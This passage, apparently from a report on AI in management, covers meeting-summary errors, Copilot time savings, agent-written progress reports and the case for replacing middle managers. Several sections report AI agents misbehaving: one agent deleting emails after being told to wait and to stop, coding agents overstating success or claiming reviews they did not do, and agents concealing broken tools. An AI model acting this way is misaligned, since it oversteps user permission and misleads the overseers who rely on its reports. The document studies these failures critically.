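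Such a rate depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. For a fifth of the notes, the researchers kept the model, evidence and settings the same but replaced the strict review instruction with a lenient one. The share of suspected errors that counted as real rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. Differing standards may also explain why omissions made up 23.1% of the errors in this audit but between 54% and 86% in earlier ones.

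Ramnath and colleagues applied a demanding standard to 192 summaries that Llama 3.3 had written of chats between a person and an AI assistant. Human annotators found invented or distorted content in 70.3% of the summaries, and a speaker's claim presented as fact in 20.8%. The summary left out an entire turn of the conversation in 29.7% of cases, most often one from the middle. Newer models may well make fewer errors, but a meeting of eight people gives them more chances to make one than a two-party chat does.

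These studies do not give a general error rate for office summaries. A company that wants to measure the rate for its own meetings first has to decide what counts as an error. A practical definition would be anything that changes who does what by when, which would include the lawyer's missing condition but not a clumsy sentence about the weather.

### Time saved by summaries and drafts

The Copilot experiment by Dillon and colleagues provides early evidence on whether such tools save time. It ran in 2023 and 2024, when each firm could buy at most 300 licences. The firms assigned some by lottery, so workers with and without Copilot should have been similar in other respects. The researchers compared the two groups' software logs.

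The reduction of 1.3 hours of email a week is the average effect of receiving a licence. This average includes the 10% of licence holders who never opened Copilot and the many who seldom did, since the average holder used it in only 41% of the weeks. It is the relevant figure for a company deciding whether to buy licences for a whole department, because some of its staff will also ignore the tool.

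The larger figure, 3.6 hours, is an estimate for people who became regular users because they received a licence. Comparing regular users directly with everyone else would be misleading, because people who take to a new tool may already manage their email differently. The researchers used the lottery to avoid this problem. In simplified form, the calculation is:

effect on regular users = average effect of a licence / increase in the share of regular users

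The unrounded figures, 1.29 and 3.56 hours, imply that the licence increased the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points. The calculation attributes the whole saving to these additional regular users, so 3.6 hours is too high if occasional users also saved time.

The logs count short gaps between emails as email time, so a worker who handles her email in two batches records less email time than one who looks at it all day, even if both read for equally long. Regular users gathered their email into fewer sessions and gained almost four hours a week in email-free blocks of at least 30 minutes. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the experiment, counted only time spent reading messages, at 56 firms, and found that Copilot users saved about half an hour a week. In both analyses, people replied to about as many email conversations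 as before, so the saving does not seem to come from ignoring colleagues.

Workers used Copilot most in meetings, but a licence raised weekly meeting time by only about five minutes, which could be due to chance. Time in recurring meetings did not fall either. Licence holders were slightly more likely to arrive late or leave early, which a person can do without asking anyone.

Dillon and colleagues favour the explanation that changing a meeting takes colleagues' agreement. They also consider whether summaries make meetings more productive, so that teams move more work into them and use up the time saved. They think this less likely because it should have changed the kinds of meetings people attend, and they found little sign of this in the logs. To test whether colleagues matter, they looked at workers with more licence holders among their close colleagues, and found no clear difference.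 But even in that group, only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot on average, so the test could easily have missed an effect. The average change in meeting time may also hide differences between firms, since the earlier report found as many firms with significant falls as with significant rises.

Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, and the firms had volunteered to be early users. The experiment measured time but not whether the summaries were correct. If a summary left out a condition and someone booked a printer too early as a result, the minutes saved on reading would still count as a gain. The tool has also changed a lot since 2024. A department where everyone has it might agree to drop its weekly status meeting.

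### The deleted inbox

Agents also summarise for their own use. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and a long task may exceed that limit. The program around the model then condenses the earlier part of the agent's working record, which developers call compaction. The agent continues from the shorter version, without any information left out of it.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, reportedly asked the agent OpenClaw to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". She wrote that the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction (posts reproduced in Willison, 2026).

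Her screenshots show the agent issuing commands to delete old emails while she wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW". She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* (2026) reports that the agent afterwards admitted violating her instructions. The admission is weak evidence of why it did so, because a model can produce such an apology from her complaint alone.

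The accounts differ on how many emails Yue lost. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that it "reportedly tried to delete" her emails. Yue's posts do not give a number, and one of the commands in her screenshots spared recent messages and those on a list to keep. PC Gamer (2026) reports another user's claim that sending only the word "stop" would have halted the agent, notes that Yue never did so, and says the whole story might not be real. The other reports rely on Yue's posts, and the explanation that compaction removed the instruction also comes from her.

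Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident because the same procedure had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. If her explanation is right, the test could not have revealed the problem because the inbox was too small to trigger compaction. Her request that the agent ask for approval was only a sentence in its working record. If she had given the agent permission to read her email but not delete it, it could not have deleted the messages even after losing that sentence.

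## How agents report progress to managers

A progress report covers weeks of work, so the agent that writes it has to decide which old statements are still true. For example, a lawyer's message promising to clear the packaging text on Wednesday looks the same whether she kept the promise, broke it or agreed a new date.

### From project records to a page for the director

Suppose the launch director wants a one-page progress report every Friday. The agent first reads the tickets (task entries in the project-tracking software), shared documents, changes to the product's code and the team's messages. Some agents also keep the tickets up to date. The agent in *DevNous* (2025) sorts a software team's chat messages into categories, gives each classification a confidence score between 0 and 1, and can then create or change a task.

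Next the agent infers what is finished, open or blocked. Tickets are weak evidence because people forget to update them, so the agent has to connect records of different kinds. Ding, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows*, treat a promise as open until a later piece of work fulfils it. In one of their example projects, Hannah promises work in a chat and later delivers it by sharing a code change. Emma was in the chat but was not involved in the code change, so her records show the promise as still open. If Emma were the manager reporting upwards, she might describe finished work as late.

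On Friday, the agent might find the following in the launch department's records.

| Task | What the records contain | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Battery tests | A ticket marked "in progress", and a results file from Wednesday | Finished a day late |
| Packaging text | A promise for Wednesday, but no cleared version | Two days late |
| Printing | A slot on Thursday that nobody used | Blocked by the packaging text |
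| Support guide | A ticket marked "finished", and a document with two empty chapters | Unfinished |

The agent compares these statuses with the plan and ranks the problems. Printing probably comes first, because someone has to decide whether to pay for a rush job or move the launch. The agent passes that decision to the director as an exception. Risk reports in Asana's *Smart summaries* work similarly. The software analyses recent changes to tasks and milestones, links each risk to the relevant work and suggests a remedy. It may miss a task that everyone has quietly abandoned, because there may be no recent changes to analyse.

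The agent writes for a particular reader. The director needs to know about the printing decision and what each option costs, while the engineer needs to know which file is missing. Users of Asana's *Smart status* can tell it how to structure an update. Without instructions, it copies the structure of the previous update if there is one, so a new kind of problem may have no obvious place in the report. Asana describes the generated update as a first draft for a person to edit and post.

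Managers summarise progress in stages, with each layer condensing the report from the layer below. An agent condenses the original records once, and a director can open the records behind any sentence she doubts.

### Kai-Fu Lee's "Boss AI"

Kai-Fu Lee's company, 01.AI, uses a system that his colleagues call "Kai-Fu's Boss AI", which connects to all the company's records and communications. Lee says he once watched it identify two teams that had spent three months building the same feature, and even repeating each other's mistakes, without anyone noticing. Each team's manager could have truthfully reported good progress, because only someone who compared the teams would see the duplication.

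In a Chinese excerpt from his book, *連CEO都被蒙在鼓裡？* ("Was even the CEO kept in the dark?"), Lee also describes a manager who did hide an engineer. Lee asked Boss AI which of ten valued engineers seemed likely to leave. It named one who had stopped making substantial technical suggestions in meetings and no longer chose the hardest tasks. Lee found that the engineer's manager had kept him out of sight for fear of losing him to a more important project. The engineer stayed after Lee gave him a project of his own.

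Both stories come from Lee, the chief executive of a company that promotes the system to other firms. 01.AI's page for the book, *AI Native*, offers Boss AI as a remedy for hierarchies in which "truth is filtered layer by layer". Lee describes two successes but does not say how many false alarms the system raised or how much duplicated work it missed.

### How well agents infer the state of a project

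In a more systematic test, Ding and colleagues asked agents 1,573 questions about 30 simulated software projects, such as which promises were still open on a given date. They scored most questions with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when an answer omits a correct item or includes a wrong one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered the questions with different amounts of help.

| What the model received | Score on open promises and blockers | Score on all structured questions |
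|---|---|---|
| Search tools | 21.6 | 31.4 |
| The whole project history | 50.2 | 52.9 |
| Only the relevant records | 67.2 | 66.9 |
| The relevant records and their correct status | 78.1 | 78.1 |

An office agent usually has to search for its evidence, as in the first row, where it found only about half of the records needed for the answers. None of the three systems that first organised the records into a graph or linked notes did better overall, and two did much worse.

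The model made mistakes even when it had the right records. In one case, an employee had promised to handle an integration and lead an update to a data pipeline, but had finished only the integration. When the model used search tools, it listed an unrelated promise as open. When the researchers supplied exactly the right records, it found both promises but marked both as completed. It correctly identified which promise was still open only when it also received the status of each one. Accurate tickets would therefore help a reporting agent a great deal, but keeping them accurate is part of the work that managers hope to hand over.

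Promises are vaguer and ownership is less certain in real projects than in the simulated ones, which follow fixed workflows. But the scoring is strict, and a director could still use a report that omitted a minor promise. The test also does not assess how agents judge priorities, so it provides no evidence on whether an agent would put the printing decision at the top of the page.

### One report compared with three layers of managers

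An agent can make many mistakes and still do better than the managers it replaces. Suppose that 100 important items arise in a department, and that three layers of managers each pass on 90% of what they hear:

100 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9

About 73 of the 100 items reach the top. A single system that reads the original records and catches 95% of the items would deliver 95. The percentages are invented, but they show how three careful managers in a row can lose more than a quarter of the items. The system has to catch more than 73 items to beat this chain, and the agents that Ding and colleagues tested with search tools would probably not reach that number.

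The comparison changes when several people need the information. If three directors read the same report, all of them miss the same five items, and none can learn about those items from the others. Suppose instead that each director hears from a separate chain of managers. Each now misses 27 items, but they are mostly different ones. If the chains lose items independently, the number that all three directors miss is:

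100 × 0.271³ ≈ 2

Together, the directors know about 98 items, three more than the readers of the single report, although each director knows far less. They benefit only if they talk to one another, and three chains of managers are expensive. Managers in one company also share assumptions and may all avoid the same embarrassing subject, so their omissions will overlap more than the calculation assumes. It would be cheaper to keep one chain alongside the system. On the calculation's assumptions, the two together would miss only one or two items in 100.

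### What the records leave out or distort

The items a system misses are unlikely to be a random sample, because some facts never enter a record, such as what the engineer hears from the test lab by phone, and people may have a reason to keep others out. In another excerpt, *開會猛點頭散會全搞丟？* ("Nodding in the meeting, everything lost afterwards?"), Lee describes the "pocket veto", in which a manager agrees to a project in a meeting and then lets it disappear among other work. The records contain only the agreement. When the project stalls, the manager can blame untidy data or a complicated process, which are often real problems. A colleague who knows the manager might guess the true reason, but an agent would have to infer it from delays that have several possible explanations.

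Employees may also change what they write once they know that a system reads it. When Lee asked Boss AI which engineers helped their colleagues most, it looked for people who patiently answered questions in group chats and tickets and received sincere thanks. Anyone who learns this can answer questions in public and arrange to be thanked there. A cautious engineer who writes "probably fixed, needs another test" may also be rated lower than one who writes "fixed". This is a prediction about staff, but research on software gives it some support. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which confident closing language could sway language models that were judging whether a task was complete.

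Employees can also respond to such a system by writing less. Ding and colleagues warn that software that can reconstruct the state of a project could be used for intrusive monitoring. If people move awkward conversations to the phone, the agent's reports will miss the doubts and disagreements that the director most needs to hear about.

Even complete and honest records can mislead an agent that counts activity as progress. Lee's excerpt *修50個Bug是隱患？* ("Is fixing 50 bugs a hidden danger?") compares two engineers whose quarterly reports each listed about 50 repaired software faults. One had also introduced five new faults, leaving the product with 45 fewer overall, while the other had introduced 60, leaving it with ten more. Their old performance reports made them look equally capable. Boss AI could tell them apart because Lee and his colleagues had first decided to measure the faults each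 engineer introduced.

Lee does not always follow his own advice. In the same excerpt, he praises a vice-president who wrote nearly 300,000 lines of code with AI in a month, ten times the best monthly total of his youth. That number measures activity and would be just as high if half of the code had to be thrown away. Agents make the problem worse because they can write code, close tickets and finish documents with very little effort, so counts of these become a poorer guide to how close the launch is.

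### When agents report on their own work

In many software teams, an agent now writes the code and then describes what it did. Another agent preparing the director's report may treat that description as evidence. A false claim can then reach the director without anyone having checked it.

Yang and colleagues examined 435 reports from real sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, comparing each report with the log of what the agent had done. They found that 37% of the reports contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence, and 13% contained three or more. Many of the errors appeared in reports of work the agent had really done. For example, one agent added four files to a list of six pending tasks but reported a new total of 14 instead of 10.

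The researchers also analysed 339 claims that developers had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69% overstated success. The others included misread test results, work credited to the wrong part of a product, and guesses about a fault's cause that were presented as fact. The sample includes only errors that a developer noticed, so the proportions may differ among errors that nobody challenged.

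Agents also overstate how much they have read. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five reviewing tasks, including turning a software team's list of outstanding work into a planning brief and deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. The files were short enough for every model to process in full, and the instructions asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. They also planted defects in the files and recorded how many each agent failed to report.

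| What the agent did | Share of 1,140 runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and did not mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

In more than half of all runs, the final report would have misled its reader about how thorough the review was. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their readers would have known that the review was incomplete. The share of incomplete reviews that would have misled the reader ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

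These rates are too high to apply to office work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus. Yang and colleagues found a rate of 37% in ordinary sessions, which is a better guide to everyday software work. Neither study measured reports on tasks such as legal checks or hiring.

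Having an agent delegate work to other agents did not make its reports more candid. In a further experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues required the main agent to delegate parts of the review. More of the reviews covered every file, but 83% to 100% of the incomplete ones, depending on the model, still did not disclose the gap. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Opus 5, which the researchers quote, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". An organisation that replaces layers of managers with layers of agents can therefore still have messages degrade as they pass between layers.

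This behaviour may come from training. Developers reward a model when a grader, often another model, judges that it has completed a task. If the grader sees only a convincing report, claiming to have read 50 files earns the same reward as reading them and takes less work. Smyth and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they note that in 2025 OpenAI blamed such grading for its o3 model's false claims about its own actions. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding models for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in the experiment came out after that change, and 94% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading. Smyth and colleagues also cite an experiment by Guo and colleagues (2026), who broke agents' tools or removed files they needed, and found that agents would conceal the obstacle and report success.

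Agents' admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents built or improved other agents and then reported on their work. The logs contradicted nine of the final reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. With only 21 such reports, the true error rate for admissions could still be one in ten, but a manager with little time would do better to check claims of success first.

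### A pull request reported as "Done"

One session analysed by Yang and colleagues shows how real progress can make a false report convincing. A developer wanted an agent to update a pull request, a proposed change to a program that others review before accepting it. The agent merged the necessary changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done".

The developer then saw that the pull request still showed conflicts with the rest of the program. The agent had uploaded its work to the main project, but the pull request took its changes from a contributor's separate copy. A second upload did not remove the conflicts. The agent eventually found the mistake, sent the work to the right copy and confirmed that the conflicts were gone. Two of the researchers checked the case against the original records rather than relying on the developer's memory or the agent's apology.

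A reporting agent that looked for evidence of completion would have found 225 passed tests, a successful upload and the word "Done". These were all genuine, but they did not show that the change had reached the pull request. People can also infer too much from such evidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

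In another session, the agent made a similar mistake with software already in use. It uploaded a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy, but it was still running the old version, and the new one had not started. A director who read that in a status report might have told customers that their problem was solved.

After a developer challenged a false claim, resolving it took an average of 4.3 more messages from the developer and 12.7 minutes of recorded work by the agent. Half the cases took less than six minutes. These figures exclude the time the developer spent noticing the problem, and any harm from claims nobody questioned.

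## The argument that one system can coordinate a whole department

If an agent can write the director's Friday page from the original records, the launch department may not need team managers to compile it. In March 2026, Jack Dorsey, head of the payments company Block, and Roelof Botha of the investment firm Sequoia applied this idea to a whole company in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*. Block had announced large job cuts a month earlier, so Dorsey was also explaining a decision he had already made.

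### Three premises and a conclusion

The argument runs as follows.

1. Hierarchy exists to route information. A leader can manage only three to eight people, so a large organisation needs layers that collect reports from below and relay decisions from above.
2. Work now leaves machine-readable records. When staff work remotely, their decisions, discussions, code, designs and plans all exist as recorded actions.
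3. One system can turn those records into a continuously updated picture of the whole company.
4. A company with such a system therefore has no need for a permanent layer of middle managers.

Dorsey and Botha trace the problem back to the Roman army, where eight soldiers shared a tent under one leader and ten such groups formed a century. When each leader supervises only a few people, a large organisation needs many layers of management, which slow information down. Companies such as Zappos and Valve tried to do without conventional managers, but Zappos lost many employees and Valve's model proved hard to extend beyond a few hundred people. Dorsey and Botha attribute these difficulties to the lack of a good enough substitute for managers in routing information, which they say AI now provides.

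Block calls the substitute the company world model, a continuously updated machine record of what people are building, what is blocked, where resources are going and what is working. In the launch department, the engineer could see from this record that the printer was waiting, without a manager telling her.

Block also plans a customer world model, based on payments through its products Cash App and Square. Software would use it to assemble offers, such as a short-term loan for a restaurant about to run low on cash. If an offer required something Block lacked, the missing piece would go on the list of things to build, which product managers draw up in most companies.

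Three roles remain for people.

| Role | What the person does | Example from the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Individual contributor | Builds or runs one part of the business, with the world model supplying the context a manager used to give | The engineer who tests the battery |
| Directly responsible individual | Owns a problem that crosses teams, perhaps for 90 days, and can draw on people from each team | Somebody who gets the packaging to the printer |
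| Player-coach | Does the team's own kind of work and helps its members develop | A senior engineer who also trains junior ones |

People also remain responsible for ethical decisions, new situations and cases where a mistake could destroy the company. Dorsey and Botha acknowledge that Block is at an early stage and that parts of the plan will probably break before they work.

### How many managers a wider span saves

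Suppose a company has *N* workers, every manager has *s* direct reports, and the numbers divide evenly. It needs *N*/*s* managers for the workers, *N*/*s*² managers for those managers, and so on up to one person at the top:

*N*/*s* + *N*/*s*² + … + 1 = (*N* − 1)/(*s* − 1)

For 4,096 workers, the totals are:

| Span of control | Managers in each layer | All managers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 512 + 64 + 8 + 1 | 585 |
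| 16 | 256 + 16 + 1 | 273 |
| 64 | 64 + 1 | 65 |

Doubling the span from 8 to 16 removes 312 managers and one layer. Doubling it twice more, to 64, removes only another 208, because fewer managers are left.

If each manager has 8 direct reports, 512 of the 585 managers supervise workers directly, and only 72 are between them and the person at the top. A company that removed those 72 would save few salaries and leave 512 managers reporting to one person. Most of the saving therefore has to come from cutting front-line managers, who also train people and judge their work.

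Dorsey and Botha give this duty to player-coaches but do not specify how many people each one can look after. If each looks after eight, the company needs 512 player-coaches. If each spent a quarter of the week on coaching, the total would equal 128 full-time jobs. This is far fewer than 585 managers, but about twice the 65 that a span of 64 seems to require.

### How many people one manager can help

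The formula gives the number of managers for any span, but not the span that a manager can cope with. The economist Luis Garicano proposed a way to work that out in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (2000), which treats managers as people who know things that workers do not. Finding out who can solve a given problem takes time, so workers learn to handle the common problems and pass the rare or difficult ones up. For example, a junior lawyer drafts standard contracts and asks a partner about an unusual clause. Alfred Sloan, a former head of General Motors, described his job similarly in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

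In a simple version of this model, the span is the number of workers whose questions fill a manager's time:

span = 1/(*h* × *q*)

Here, *q* is the share of problems that workers pass to the manager, and *h* is the time she needs for each of those problems, as a fraction of the time in which each worker meets one problem. Suppose each worker meets one problem a day and passes on one in five (*q* = 0.2), and the manager needs half a day for each problem she receives (*h* = 0.5). Ten workers send her two problems a day, which fill her day exactly, so the span is 10.

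If AI halves the share of problems that workers pass up, *q* falls to 0.1 and the span rises to 20. But if each remaining problem takes the manager twice as long, *h* rises to 1 and the span is 10 again.

Losing the easy problems would normally cancel only part of the gain. Suppose half of the problems used to take the manager a quarter of a day each and the other half three-quarters. If AI removes all the quick ones, *h* rises to 0.75 and the span rises from 10 to about 13. The span would stay at 10 only if the quick problems had taken no time, or if the difficult ones became slower to solve, for example because the manager first had to work out what an agent had already tried.

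A company world model could also widen the span without solving any problems itself. If it gave the manager all the facts about a delay at once, she might need a quarter of a day instead of half, which would raise the span from 10 to 20. But the formula assumes that she does nothing except answer questions. If she spends two days a week on coaching and appraisals, three-fifths of her time is left, and the original span of 10 falls to 6.

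The formula makes Dorsey and Botha's claim easier to test. A company could count how many problems its managers receive and how long each one takes, before and after introducing the system. If both numbers stay the same, a better view of the company will not let anyone manage more people.

### AI as a worker and as a problem solver

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI agents to this model. It ranks everyone, including the AI, on one scale of knowledge from 0 to 1. Somebody at 0.8 can solve 80% of problems and passes the other 20% to someone who knows more. The agents can do routine work or answer other workers' questions. Computing power is plentiful in the model, so people's time limits how much people and agents can do together.

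The effect on people depends on how much the AI knows. If it knows about as much as the people who did routine work before, it provides cheap labour that still needs help with exceptions, so demand for problem solvers rises and some people move from routine work into problem solving. If the AI knows as much as the former problem solvers, workers take their questions to it, the least knowledgeable problem solvers move back to routine work, and those who remain each help more workers.

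Dorsey and Botha's conclusion follows only if the AI is the more capable kind. Suppose the launch department's system can draft packaging text but cannot judge whether a claim about the battery is lawful. The marketing staff will probably produce more versions, and the lawyer will have more to check. If the system can judge such claims as well as she can, she needs to see only the rare cases it cannot resolve.

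A problem solver in this model does not have to be anyone's boss. Dorsey and Botha could accept these results and call the lawyer an individual contributor whom others consult. The company would then list fewer managers, but people would still bring her as many questions.

Dorsey and Botha also argue that giving every employee an AI assistant leaves the existing structure in place and improves it only slightly. Ide and Talamàs partly agree, since total output in their model is higher when AI can work on its own than when it can only advise. But the most knowledgeable people gain most from AI that works alone, while the least knowledgeable do better with AI that only advises. A company could therefore produce more while leaving many of its staff worse off.

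In the same model, no firm uses AI both as the worker and as the problem solver above it, because both would get stuck on the same problems. That assumption is too strict for real agents, since a second agent may have different records or notice a mistake on another attempt. The result is still a reason to doubt that a hierarchy of agents built on one AI model can replace both a lawyer and her boss.

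The single scale is the model's least realistic feature, because an agent may know thousands of regulations and still not know which lab manager always promises too much. *The Turing Valley* (2024) replaces the scale with several kinds of knowledge, so nobody can rank people and machines from best to worst. In this version, they can solve problems together that neither could solve alone. Human time is still the bottleneck, because there is far more computing power than there are people to work with it.

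### What hierarchy does besides routing information

Dorsey and Botha's own history suggests that managers have always done more than pass on messages. A Roman commander also had authority to give orders. The Prussian army created its General Staff partly to supply talents its generals lacked, which is closer to Garicano's explanation. The New York and Erie Railroad drew up its organisational chart in the 1850s, when informal management was failing and collisions were killing people. A railway needs someone with the authority to stop trains as well as information about where they are.

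Conflicting interests are the clearest case where information is not enough. When two teams want the same designer, a company world model can show everyone the effects of each delay. But if the agreed priorities do not determine which team goes first, somebody has to tell one team to wait, and that team has to accept the decision.

None of the three roles is an obvious choice to settle competing claims on staff. Dorsey and Botha give a directly responsible individual full authority to draw on other teams for the problem she owns. Suppose one such person is responsible for the packaging and another for the support guide, and both claim the same designer. Dorsey and Botha do not explain who decides when both have full authority. They could reply that shared facts would prevent disputes caused by misunderstandings, leaving only a few real conflicts for a senior leader to settle. That would work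 in a department of 60, but a company with thousands of workers may have too many such conflicts for a handful of leaders.

Economists have also explained hierarchies as a way to give people incentives or coordinate their decisions. In *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013) accept that these explanations may matter, but consider the cost of acquiring and communicating knowledge more important. Their position gives Dorsey and Botha some support, though a manager who supplies knowledge is harder to replace than one who only relays reports.

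The evidence from companies that tried to work without managers is inconclusive. Lin (2026), in *AI Organizations Without Managers*, sides with Dorsey and Botha. About 18% of employees left Zappos when it replaced managers with Holacracy, a system of written roles and self-governing "circles". Lin's explanation is that the company had no automatic way to collect information, so coordination work moved into governance meetings and negotiations about procedure. A company world model might have shortened the meetings in which people exchanged facts, but it would have helped less with negotiations over who could decide what.

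### What the records leave to people

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people can use but cannot fully put into words. An engineer may sense from the lab manager's tone that Tuesday's test will slip, even though she cannot point to anything he said. Dorsey and Botha accept that their system will miss such things, and they list intuition, cultural context, trust and "the feeling in a room" among the things only people can perceive.

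This concession weakens their case for removing managers. The person who books the printer needs to know about the engineer's suspicion. In many departments, a team manager would hear about it over coffee and pass it on. The engineer could tell the system instead, but she may not want a permanent record of her doubt about a colleague.

Ide and Talamàs offer a partial reply. Modern AI learns from examples, so it can pick up skills that nobody has managed to write down as rules. This works well where there are many examples, as with contracts. But a lab manager who has run six tests for the department provides very few, and what an agent learns about him is useless once he leaves.

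Dorsey and Botha also rely on the quality of Block's payment data. They call money "the most honest signal in the world", arguing that people lie in surveys but reveal what they want when they spend. That claim is about customers, whereas the company world model depends on messages, plans and tickets. Employees write these for colleagues and bosses to read, so a ticket marked "finished" is more like a survey answer than a payment.

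The argument also applies more easily to some employers than others. Block's staff work remotely by default, and much of what they make is software. Lin would keep the hierarchy where a company cannot collect information automatically, or where highly standardised work benefits from clear command. Lin's examples are steel plants, traditional banking, logistics and public health services.

### Eleven agents in six departments

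Even with complete records, the system has to get the right information to the right place and act on it. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulated company called EntCollabBench. Its eleven agents work in IT, human resources, customer service, shared services, engineering, and a centre that rules on requests under company policy. Each agent can use only the tools and data for its own role and has to ask other agents for everything else. The agents receive a business goal and have to work out whom to involve.

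The 300 tasks fall into two groups. In 200 operational tasks, agents change the company's records, for example by logging a fault, revising a help article or scheduling a meeting. In the other 100 tasks, finance, legal and procurement agents decide whether a request complies with written rules. Some tasks in each group have several linked stages. A task counts as complete only if every agent involved did its part correctly.

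| Model | All tasks | Operational, one stage | Operational, several stages | Policy, one stage | Policy, several stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.0% | 61.3% | 50.0% | 78.8% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.3% | 52.5% | 45.0% | 80.0% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.7% | 42.5% | 50.0% | 78.8% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 41.9% | 45.0% | 63.8% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.3% | 40.6% | 5.0% | 67.5% | 30.0% |
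| GPT-5-mini | 32.0% | 19.4% | 7.5% | 67.5% | 40.0% |

Strong models often did more than 80% of the individual agents' jobs correctly, and much of the loss therefore came from combining those jobs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 78.3% of the stages in the longer operational tasks but completed only half of the tasks. These tasks typically had three stages, and a failure at one stage counts as a failure at every later one. The figures therefore imply that the model passed the first two stages more than 90% of the time on average, and that most failures came at the last stage.

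The last stage was usually coordination work. Agents had to email people, arrange meetings and post messages, and they did this worse than Yu and colleagues expected, given how simple the tools were. They used the wrong sender, confused account names with email addresses, or treated a pronoun in the instructions as the name of a channel. GPT-5.4 often failed at this stage, which helps to explain its 5% result.

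Many other failures occurred when one agent handed work to another. Some agents never made the necessary request, and others made it without attaching the article or file, so the next agent could not do its job. Agents that could not find an existing record sometimes created a new one. If that happened in the launch department, there might be two tickets for the packaging text, one overdue and one that looked fine. A company world model would include both, and nothing would alert the director to the mistake.

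Written rules helped less than one might expect. Yu and colleagues drew 290 rules from the public handbook of the software company GitLab and from European data-protection law. The best model decided 80% of single-stage cases correctly, but on the linked cases, of which there were only 20, no model got more than eight (40%) right.

Dorsey and Botha could object that EntCollabBench tests a different kind of system from the one they propose. The benchmark separates its agents on purpose, while a company world model would let every part of the system work from the same facts. That should prevent some of the failures in which an agent lacked a file or the background to a request. But companies restrict access to salaries and medical details for good reasons, so a single system would have to enforce the same limits itself. Shared facts would also do little about emails from the wrong sender.

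The scores are a rough guide for other reasons too. Three language models decided by majority vote whether each agent had done its part. All three were also among the models tested, although the two best performers were not on the panel. The operational tasks came from 20 templates, and stronger models have appeared since. For planning, the pattern of failures is more useful than the 62%, because it shows that a person should check handovers and final messages first.

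### Accountability and the next generation of managers

Dorsey and Botha's plan has one advantage for accountability, since each problem that crosses teams has a single named owner. In an ordinary hierarchy, the team manager, her boss and the head of legal may all have handled a false claim on the packaging, and each can blame the others.

But that person may have had little chance to prevent the mistake. If she read in the company world model that the lawyer had cleared the text, she could reasonably blame whoever runs the model, and they could blame the lawyer's ambiguous message. A 90-day assignment may also end before the first customer complains. Like Lee, Lin argues that a person has to bear the consequences of a decision. That means little unless the owner has enough time and access to check the system's output.

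Removing managers also removes the jobs in which people learn to manage. A new team leader usually starts with a few colleagues and small disputes, and gets help from a boss who has handled similar ones. Ide and Talamàs cite research by Beane and Anthony in investment banks, where junior analysts became more distant from senior partners as AI took over tasks that had involved the juniors. Their own model holds everyone's knowledge fixed, so it cannot show where the next generation of problem solvers would come from.

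Dorsey and Botha propose player-coaches as the answer to this problem. Somebody who still writes code can teach it from recent experience, and will have more time to do so without status meetings. But at the life sciences company that nearly tripled its managers' spans, coaching suffered although daily operations held up. The plan therefore depends on Block protecting its player-coaches' time when a deadline approaches.

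### Who gains authority from the system

Dorsey and Botha expect decisions to move down to the people closest to the customer. Research on older technology suggests that they could also move up. Bloom and colleagues distinguish between information technology, which makes it easier to find things out, and communication technology, which makes it easier to ask somebody else. A nurse with good diagnostic software can treat patients who once had to see a doctor. Ambassadors, on the other hand, used to decide matters of war and peace on their own because they could not reach their government in time, but now they can call home for instructions.

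The researchers looked for both effects in American and European manufacturing firms. Plant managers had more autonomy where the firm used enterprise resource planning, software that brings records of production, orders, stocks, staff and finance into one system. Workers had more autonomy where they used software for design and manufacturing. Information technology was also associated with wider spans of control. Internal networks that made communication easier were associated with less autonomy for both plant managers and workers, and had no clear effect on spans of control.

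Firms that already trust their managers might buy more software, so Bloom and colleagues also looked for differences in technology that had other causes. They used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the leading vendor of planning software began, and differences in telecommunications costs between countries. Their results became stronger, which suggests that the technology caused at least part of the change.

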